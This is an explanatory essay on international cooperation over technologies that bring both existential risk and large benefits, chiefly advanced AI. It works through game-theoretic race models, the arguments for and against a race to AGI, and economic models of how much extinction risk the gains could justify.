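# Global cooperation when existential risks and new technological opportunities arrive together

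## Why danger and opportunity together are harder to govern than either alone

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Several technologies that carry such a risk, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology, could also bring enormous gains in health, wealth and knowledge. Cooperation over these technologies means states and companies working together to limit the danger without giving up the gains. The subject grew out of the older question of how countries supply something that benefits them all when no authority above them can make any of them contribute. Economists and political scientists developed most of the relevant ideas by studying disease, pollution and arms.

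Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripple its prospects. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest example, but Ord also includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. A new dark age that ended after some centuries would not qualify, however terrible it was. People cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, because they would have no second chance, and Ord thinks these risks demand coordination between generations as well as between countries.

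Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2024), object to defining existential risk as lost potential, because any definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's idea of what is valuable. In diplomacy, this objection matters more for outcomes short of extinction. Hardly any government would dispute that extinction is bad, but governments could easily disagree about which surviving societies count as failures.

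### Two games that look alike

A collective action problem arises when each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. Global public goods are especially prone to this problem. They benefit every country, whether or not it helped pay for them, and one country can enjoy them without leaving less for the rest. Safety from extinction is one of the purest examples. The economist Scott Barrett explains the difficulty in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A state can tax, conscript and fine its citizens, so it can pay for an army that none of them would fund voluntarily. There is no world government with such powers, so an agreement among states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worthwhile to keep.

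How hard that is depends on the payoffs. Suppose two countries each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous technology or go ahead with it. In the tables below, a higher number is a better result, and country A's result comes first. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores one point more by going ahead, whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or goes ahead too (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The next table shows a trust game, where the only change is that a country going ahead alone gets 2 instead of 4.

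| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A goes ahead** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each side does best to hold back if the other does, though it still does best to go ahead if the other goes ahead. A will hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. More generally, if the payoff from going ahead alone is T, A will hold back only if it puts the chance of B's restraint above 1/(4 − T). That threshold is one half at T = 2 and two thirds at T = 2.5. At T = 3 A would have to be certain, and above 3 no amount of trust is enough, because the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. So even before a growing prize turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, it makes restraint harder by raising the confidence each side must have in the other.

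Real disputes often contain both motives. Barrett's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* says that countries are tempted to free-ride on agreements to limit emissions, and that each may also be unwilling to cut without assurance that others will. Assurance can solve the second problem, which is a trust game, but free-riding is a prisoner's dilemma and needs enforcement. In slides on the climate negotiations, Barrett calls the international system very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

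One way to tell a coordination game from a prisoner's dilemma is to ask what the last country would do once all the others had cooperated. Barrett asks this about smallpox in the chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Eradication is a coordination game if the last infected country gains by eliminating the disease, and a prisoner's dilemma if that country would still rather not. On Barrett's reading of the costs, coordination should have been enough, though some poor countries also needed money to do their part.

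Cooperation is also easier when few countries are involved. The United States and Canada can each promise to clean up the Great Lakes if the other does, and each can believe the other's threat to stop, since neither would want to go on cleaning alone. With many countries, the threat is less credible, because the countries that carried it out would hurt themselves to punish one defector.

Such threats also work only if governments can carry them out later. Barrett (1999) wrote that decentralised decisions are fatal to the common good in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Governments normally meet again and can respond to a breach the next year. A breach that ended in an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to respond, so deterrence has to target earlier conduct, such as skipping a safety test or running a secret project.

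### Five kinds of public good

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. The following table gives one example of each type, taken from Grace's reproduction of the classification in *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016).

| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Whose cooperation it takes | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one best effort, by a country or a coalition | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable country, or enough countries to share the bill | Not normally |
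| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | Every country | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | The large contributors | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Every country able to do it | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | Enough countries to make the standard worth joining | No |

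Which countries a negotiator has to win over depends on the type of problem. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter to the climate. A climate agreement can therefore work without them, but a campaign to eradicate polio needs every country where the virus still circulates. Some coordination hardly needs negotiators. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 to reduce accidents in traffic to and from Spain, and no treaty was needed to force the change.

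Public goods that require mutual restraint are an awkward category when the technology being restrained has large benefits. Barrett counts bans on some biotechnology research as public goods of this type, but Anomaly disputes this. Many people have no informed opinion about therapeutic cloning or genetic enhancement, some would want the medical results, and a ban that only some people value is not clearly a good for everyone. Anomaly distinguishes outcomes that people collectively desire from outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory. Similarly, anyone would count avoiding an AI catastrophe as a public good, but whether a particular limit on AI is one depends on what people would lose under it and who would lose it.

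### An asteroid, a telescope and advanced AI

Three cases show what changes when danger and benefit are mixed. The first, an asteroid that might hit Earth, is almost pure danger. The Japan Times' *Main challenge is how to price carbon* (2007) retells a variant of the scenario that opens Barrett's book, in which scientists give a 10 per cent chance that an asteroid will strike within ten years, with catastrophic results. The article assumes that governments would spend whatever it took to deflect the asteroid. No government has faced that choice, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. Barrett's rule for all-or-nothing goods supports it. If the country with the most to gain values the result at more than its full cost, that country will probably supply it, alone if necessary. A rich country would value its own population's survival at many times the cost of deflection, though governments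 might still argue over who pays.

Asteroids offer a little evidence that danger alone is easier to govern. Political will to prepare for them rose to an unprecedented level after a meteoroid hit Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, according to Green's *Planetary Defense*. But even this case is not one of danger alone, because the defence may require a technology with its own risks. Green reports that most scientific opinion now seems to regard a nuclear explosion as the best defence in extreme cases, and perhaps the only one. The Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* warns that a nuclear programme against asteroids would severely challenge the legal limits on nuclear weapons on Earth.

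A large shared telescope is close to pure opportunity. Typically no single country values the knowledge enough to pay for the whole instrument, but all of them together do. Barrett describes the European particle-physics laboratory CERN and the ITER fusion reactor project in these terms, and thinks such projects are likely to happen as long as countries coordinate their contributions. If the talks fail, the world goes without a telescope, but nobody is worse off than before. The project also doesn't require any country to refrain from anything.

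With advanced AI, the same act brings both the benefit and the danger. Suppose a country gains G by going ahead, its project adds p to the probability of a catastrophe, and the country would lose L in that catastrophe. A self-interested country goes ahead if G is larger than pL. If N countries would each lose L, their combined expected loss is NpL. For example, suppose a project brings its own country a gain of 50 and adds a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which ten countries, including that one, would each lose 1,000. The country's own expected loss is only 10, so it proceeds, but the combined expected loss is 100, so the ten lose on balance. In the asteroid case G is zero, since nobody gains by letting it hit, and in the telescope case p is zero. AI is the only one of the three cases in which restraint means that somebody gives up a large gain.

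That calculation is unfair to the developers in one respect, because the gains also cross borders, and halting a useful technology would deprive bystanders of them. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, whom Barrett cites, estimated in 1997 that research in the industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion, equal to nearly half of that year's official aid.

A country that knew it was risking its own extinction might stop without a treaty, but only while its own project was the main source of danger. If the added risk in the example were 10 per cent, the country's own expected loss would be 100 against a gain of 50, so it would stop. Once rivals are going ahead anyway, stopping removes only part of the risk and forfeits all of the country's gain. Ord made this point in the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), saying that caution would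 not be very hard in a "single player game", but that if one country holds off, others may run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. Ord concluded at the time that arguing against technological progress was a poor use of effort, and that better institutions for escaping prisoner's dilemmas were a more promising aim.

Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, finds that fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology and AI can all bring great benefits and great harm, and that efforts to restrain them have met the same argument, that if we do not build it someone else will. People make this argument out of hope as well as greed. The study of existential risk began among transhumanists, who hope to transform the human condition through technology. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe them as fearing uncontrolled AI while still calling for more research on it.

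It is unclear which of Barrett's types AI belongs to. Grace splits the problem in two. The technical work of making superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work) safe is a single best effort, and some government would probably attempt it if there were no race. Keeping any one country from seizing the benefits for itself requires mutual restraint, which is much harder to secure. There is also a case for weakest link, because if a single careless developer could release a system that nobody can control, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in that class, and expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. It is hard to see what similar preparations could protect a country from an uncontrollable superintelligence.

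In Grace's analysis, governments run the projects, but companies lead AI development today. This makes part of the problem easier to manage, because a state can compel the firms on its own territory, though not those on a rival's.

### How the gains obstruct agreement, and how they can help

The potential gains make agreement harder in several ways. If most of them go to whoever develops a technology first, parties have an incentive to race, cutting precautions to get it before the others. Parties that expect different gains, or estimate the danger differently, disagree about how much risk is acceptable. When a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and destructive uses, banning the weapon can also take away the benefits. Even parties that agree on the danger may quarrel over how to divide the gains, especially if the division will leave one of them strong enough to break the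 agreement later. And when several such technologies mature within a few years of each other, governments face more decisions than they have time to make well.

But gains also give negotiators something to trade. Barrett argues in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods chapter that differences in what countries want and fear can make a public good easier to supply, because those who benefit most can compensate the others with side payments. The 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, did this by covering the agreed extra costs of developing countries that complied. A technology that creates new wealth could fund similar compensation, either in money or in access to the technology. Suppose that sharing these gains only with countries that keep to the limits raises the payoff from mutual restraint in the first payoff table from 3 to 5.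 Because going ahead alone still yields 4, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game.

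## How the prize for winning turns a shared danger into a race

The payoff tables above use an assumed reward for going ahead alone. Formal models of technology races derive this reward from the size of the prize, the size of the danger and the speed a party gains by cutting precautions. Most of them build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

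### Safety as the price of speed

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

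A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − W if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. W is the winner's advantage over the loser, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. It ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all). The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

The answer depends on how many teams there are and what they know about each other. The following table uses the report's formulas to give the probability of disaster in a winner-takes-all race where capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 2.

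| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Carelessness hurts a team only if it wins, so a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by being careless than a team with a one-in-two chance. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because extra teams then make a weak and reckless winner less likely.

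Surprisingly, teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner takes risks only when all the teams are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by W, up to a maximum of 1, so one close rival is enough to make it lower its safety level.

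This result would trouble anyone who hopes to verify an arms-control agreement, because verifying means learning what rivals are doing. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the result depends on assuming the highest score always wins. In their model, a higher score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high enough that a small lead nearly settles the race. Otherwise, public knowledge makes the race safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

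Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The United States built fast in ignorance of the true balance, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the satellite race, knowledge of a rival's position sped things up. The Soviet Union showed in October 1957 that it was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. The researchers picked these cases to fit their model's categories, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

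### When catastrophe can be worse than total defeat

In both models, a disaster scores 0, and so does losing a winner-takes-all race to a rival. Extinction therefore counts as worse than defeat only if the loser of a safe race keeps some of the gains, and never as worse than losing everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for such a prohibition in 2025.

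Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each must either race or pause. Five quantities matter.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | The frontrunner's lead | 0 (parity) |
| Winner's advantage, W | How much better off the winner is than the loser | 1 |
| Cost of catastrophe, C | The loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1 | Varies |
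| Uncertainty, σ | How easily luck can overturn a lead | 0.1 |
| Safety level, s | The chance that the winner keeps control of its system | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

Roussel and colleagues judged the risk from racing to be 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ only affects which one wins.

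If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp is the exponential function. That is one half at parity. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 in the example and raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Let Q be the probability that the rival would win if both made the same choice. Comparing expected payoffs then gives two thresholds for each state:

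- It pauses if its rival pauses when C is at least [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × Q − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when C is at least [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × Q − 1.

At parity, with the values above, the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59 both states race, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds the states are in a trust game, labelled Trust, in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 8.86 each state does best to pause whatever the other does, and the outcome is Safe Harmony.

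A fourth outcome, Subversion, can occur only when one state is ahead of the other. The frontrunner is so likely to win, and so afraid of catastrophe, that it pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard takes advantage of the pause and races. The next table applies the thresholds to three different leads, keeping the other values the same.

| Lead (Δ) | Frontrunner pauses if the laggard does | Frontrunner pauses regardless | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does | Laggard pauses regardless | Outcome when C = 2 |
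|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 | Trust |
| 0.1 | C above 0.39 | C above 4.31 | C above 2.79 | C above 13.42 | Preemption |
| 0.2 | Any C | C above 1.35 | C above 3.56 | C above 16.38 | Subversion |

On these numbers, a narrow lead is worse than a tie. A laggard that is 0.1 behind will probably lose if both pause, but racing gains it 0.15, enough to overtake a frontrunner that pauses. Expecting that, the frontrunner races too. At a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner can pause and still be more likely to win, but the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. Both states would pause at this lead only if C exceeded 3.56. A responsible frontrunner with a comfortable lead may therefore still be unable to prevent a dangerous race.

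A laggard does not always gamble on a risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back until it has caught up.

### What a bigger prize does

C is the loss from a catastrophe divided by the value of the prize. If the prize grows while the danger stays the same, C falls, and states can move from a trust game into a race. This example uses the model of Roussel and colleagues, though the numbers are not theirs. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 2 units, and the two states are at parity, with W at 1. Increasing the prize from 1 unit to 2 lowers C from 2 to 1. The table gives one state's expected payoff as a fraction of the prize.

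| What happens | Prize of 1 (C = 2) | Prize of 2 (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Both race | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.06 | 0.06 |

With the smaller prize, the two states face a demanding trust game, in which each would have to be about 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause before pausing itself. With the larger prize, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when the prize reaches about 1.26. The technology is no more dangerous with the larger prize, and both states would still be better off if both paused.

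Even if the prize stays at 2, mutual pausing becomes stable again once W drops below about 0.77, which means that the loser of a safe race gets at least 23 per cent of what the winner gets. The obvious way to lower W is to share the gains. *The IAEA Solution* models one agreement to do this, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous work.

Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and that a moratorium is therefore becoming more plausible. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, polls showing public alarm, and the international summits and safety institutes that followed. All of this is evidence of fear, but the ratio C also depends on how big the prize looks. The advances in AI that frighten people also make the prize look bigger, so C may have risen or fallen.

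The model's definition of a pause also makes a moratorium look too easy to sustain. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins the whole prize, with no risk. That describes slow and careful development better than it describes a ban. If a ban instead meant that nobody ever built the technology, and each state's payoff was 0, a state that broke the ban would have no competitor and would expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Keeping the ban would then be the better choice only if C were above about 5.7, instead of 1.59.

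### Which game are states in?

The popular argument that "if we don't build it, they will" treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, and the title of a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, flatly contradicts it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a more conditional answer than their title suggests. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, and their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. Let A be the payoff to the country that gets AGI first and B the payoff to the other. Let x be the chance, below one half, that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one, and K the cost that both bear if either accelerates. The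 game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K

and a coordination game, of the same kind as the trust game above, if K is the larger. For example, with A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, accelerating alone is worth 2 units, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma as long as they put the shared cost below 2.

In this model the cost K is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is accelerating loses nothing by joining in, so no value of K, however large, would make it hold back. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a country that holds back has some chance of winning and preventing the catastrophe. The two models imply different choices for a government that is sure its rival will race because they make different assumptions about how the risk arises. Neither team has evidence that settles which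 assumption is right.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the premises used to justify it, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that a race would then raise the risks of great-power war, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy, and that states concerned with survival should see the situation as a trust game. But a decisive advantage also pushes W towards 1, which makes racing more attractive. Their conclusion holds only if the added danger outweighs this stronger incentive to race.

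Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them as the argument goes on. Only the order of the payoff numbers is meant to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
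| A mutual race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing both governments that racing each other would be terrible doesn't by itself give either a reason to stop, because each still prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. It stops being a prisoner's dilemma only when racing alone looks less rewarding or mutual restraint looks more rewarding. Much therefore depends on whether the winner could dominate everyone else.

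### The case for racing

Many people who want the United States to race accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to four premises: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, that national security therefore depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a country that pauses alone leaves AGI development to a government that may be less careful. If an authoritarian state won and made its rule permanent, the result could be the inescapable dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

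Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, argued that a country needs a lead to be careful. In his view, the United States could use part of a "healthy lead" to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their designers intend, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Race models give this argument some support. In the original model with public knowledge, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead.

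Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study, and delay would postpone any help AGI could give in curing diseases and raising incomes. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that acceleration could also make relations between the powers more stable.

The US government has largely adopted the competitive part of the argument. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Critics of a moratorium at the American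 Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition. They concluded that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues reply that a race exposes the country that starts it to three risks. One is that it loses. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Leads may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop the best-resourced states from stealing models. A rival that can steal the leader's models gets much of the benefit of the leader's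 haste. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would bring domination. That might require a lead of many steps, and diminishing returns to computing power make so large a lead harder to gain. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could widen the gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

The second risk is war. A race would speed up military automation and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side could misjudge the balance of power or fear that it was about to shift. States that feared such a shift have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about applying this to AI, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction.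 They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

Loss of control over AI is the risk with no precedent in earlier arms races. Racing takes time and researchers away from safety, and encourages secrecy that makes joint safety work harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. Safety research does need frontier systems, as is sometimes claimed, but it also needs enough time to work with them. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

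Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead in AI to work on safety requires much more than the lead itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then persuade China to accept its terms or disarm it without intolerable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. A monopoly on superintelligence could even give a would-be dictator inside the United States the means to take over. These objections don't make the plan impossible.

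Whether China is already racing is also open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was constructed and promoted almost entirely by US-associated actors. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country that believes it is in such a race. Alibaba's announcement is some evidence that China is racing, but it reflects a company's ambitions rather than government policy. If China isn't racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

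Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic because each side's conduct affects the other's. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest version of the case for racing unanswered. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, avoid the choice by recommending that the United States try neither to win the race nor to slow it. They want it to focus on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, partly by preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons.

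### Two players, one round, one estimate of the risk

All these conclusions rest on simple models of international politics. Most have two players, each a country with a single will. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by arguing that only two states have the necessary computing power and talent, though they expect that more players would make a moratorium harder. But within each country, companies compete and politicians face elections, so a government might race for short-term reasons even if restraint served the national interest.

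The assumption that countries choose only once matters more. Abraham and colleagues also model a game in which countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI, and collect smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, so that both would lose the later returns from restraint. That threat can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that mutual restraint yields higher interim returns and AGI is far enough away. The countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but only one if the chance is 50 per cent, in which case the threat is a weak deterrent. An agreement should therefore be easier to sustain while AGI still looks distant.

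Repeated interaction does not always help rivals cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In a single round, each sabotages the other, and repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating existential risks.

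Most of the models also stop when somebody wins. In reality, the loser might carry on and build its own system, which could also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a version in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the whole burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

Finally, Roussel and colleagues assume that both states estimate the danger equally. Suppose instead that at parity, with W at 1 and C at 2, one government puts the risk from racing at 15 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. They agree about everything else, including how much speed racing would gain. The more worried government would pause if it trusted its rival to do the same. The other would race even against a rival that was certain to pause, and would keep racing until C reached about 6.8.

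## Why parties disagree about how much risk the gains are worth

Governments can disagree about whether to risk a catastrophe because they estimate the danger differently. They can also agree on its probability and still disagree, because they value the gains differently.

Suppose a technology carries a one-time risk of extinction, δ. Let V₁ be the value of life with the technology and V₀ the value of life without it, and count extinction as zero. Going ahead is worthwhile if

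(1 − δ) × V₁ > V₀

so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − V₀/V₁. A technology that made life 10 per cent better would justify a risk of up to 9 per cent, and one that doubled the value of life would justify 50 per cent. These look like large risks to take for such gains, but they follow directly from the rule. What people dispute is how much better life would become, how long it would last and whose lives belong in the sum. The cost of catastrophe in the race models depends on the same judgements.

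### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

The economist Charles Jones applied this rule to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. The answer depends heavily on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, the benefit of one more dollar falls to half its previous value if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. If γ is 1, every doubling adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can rise without limit, but at any higher value it approaches a ceiling.

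Jones starts from estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. If γ is 2 and a year of life today has a value of 6, that value can't rise above 7, even with infinite consumption. Jumping from 6 to 7 at once would justify a one-in-seven risk, or 14 per cent. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually bring much of the same improvement without any risk from AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 per cent in Jones's baseline.

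The next table gives the highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting in Jones's model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
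| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economic literature focuses on values above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which faster growth raises the extinction risk up to some limit. With γ above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk, however fast the economy grows.

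Jones also considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year of use and adds the same extinction risk each year. Society should stop using it once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. In the United States, that value is now 6. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the stopping point is 10. With γ at 1, reaching it takes 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it takes only 4.5 years, raises consumption by 57 per cent and carries a 4 per cent chance. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the stopping point is 5, which the United States has already passed, so it should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk levels to illustrate the model. But most people's uncertainty about AI risk is much wider than the gap between 1 and 2 per cent,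 and with γ at 1, that gap changes the model's result from 40 years of use to none.

Income also affects how much risk a country would accept. By the same formula, with γ at 2, a country at the average American level of consumption would accept an annual risk of up to 1.7 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. A country with half that consumption would accept up to 4 per cent, and one with twice as much only 0.8 per cent, even if all three believed the same forecasts. Jones makes the general point that poor people have more to gain from such a gamble than rich people, but a poor country that expected the gains to stay abroad would have little reason to accept any of the risk.

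### Why longer lives change the answer

In the right-hand columns of the table, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 3, this raises the acceptable risk from about 2 per cent to more than 25 per cent. Longer life has this effect because the ceiling on the benefit from consumption does not apply to it. People accept a chance of dying now in return for a lower chance of dying later, so the risk and the benefit are of the same kind. In Jones's baseline, which discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 25 per cent even if nobody became any richer.

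*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes a much larger gain in lifespan. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if medicine devised by superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares launching it to having risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

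The 97 per cent limit depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and later versions of the model allow for this. Discounting the future at 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's middle value, lowers the limit in the same calculation to about 44 per cent. Without any discounting, the limit still falls to 33 per cent if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life.

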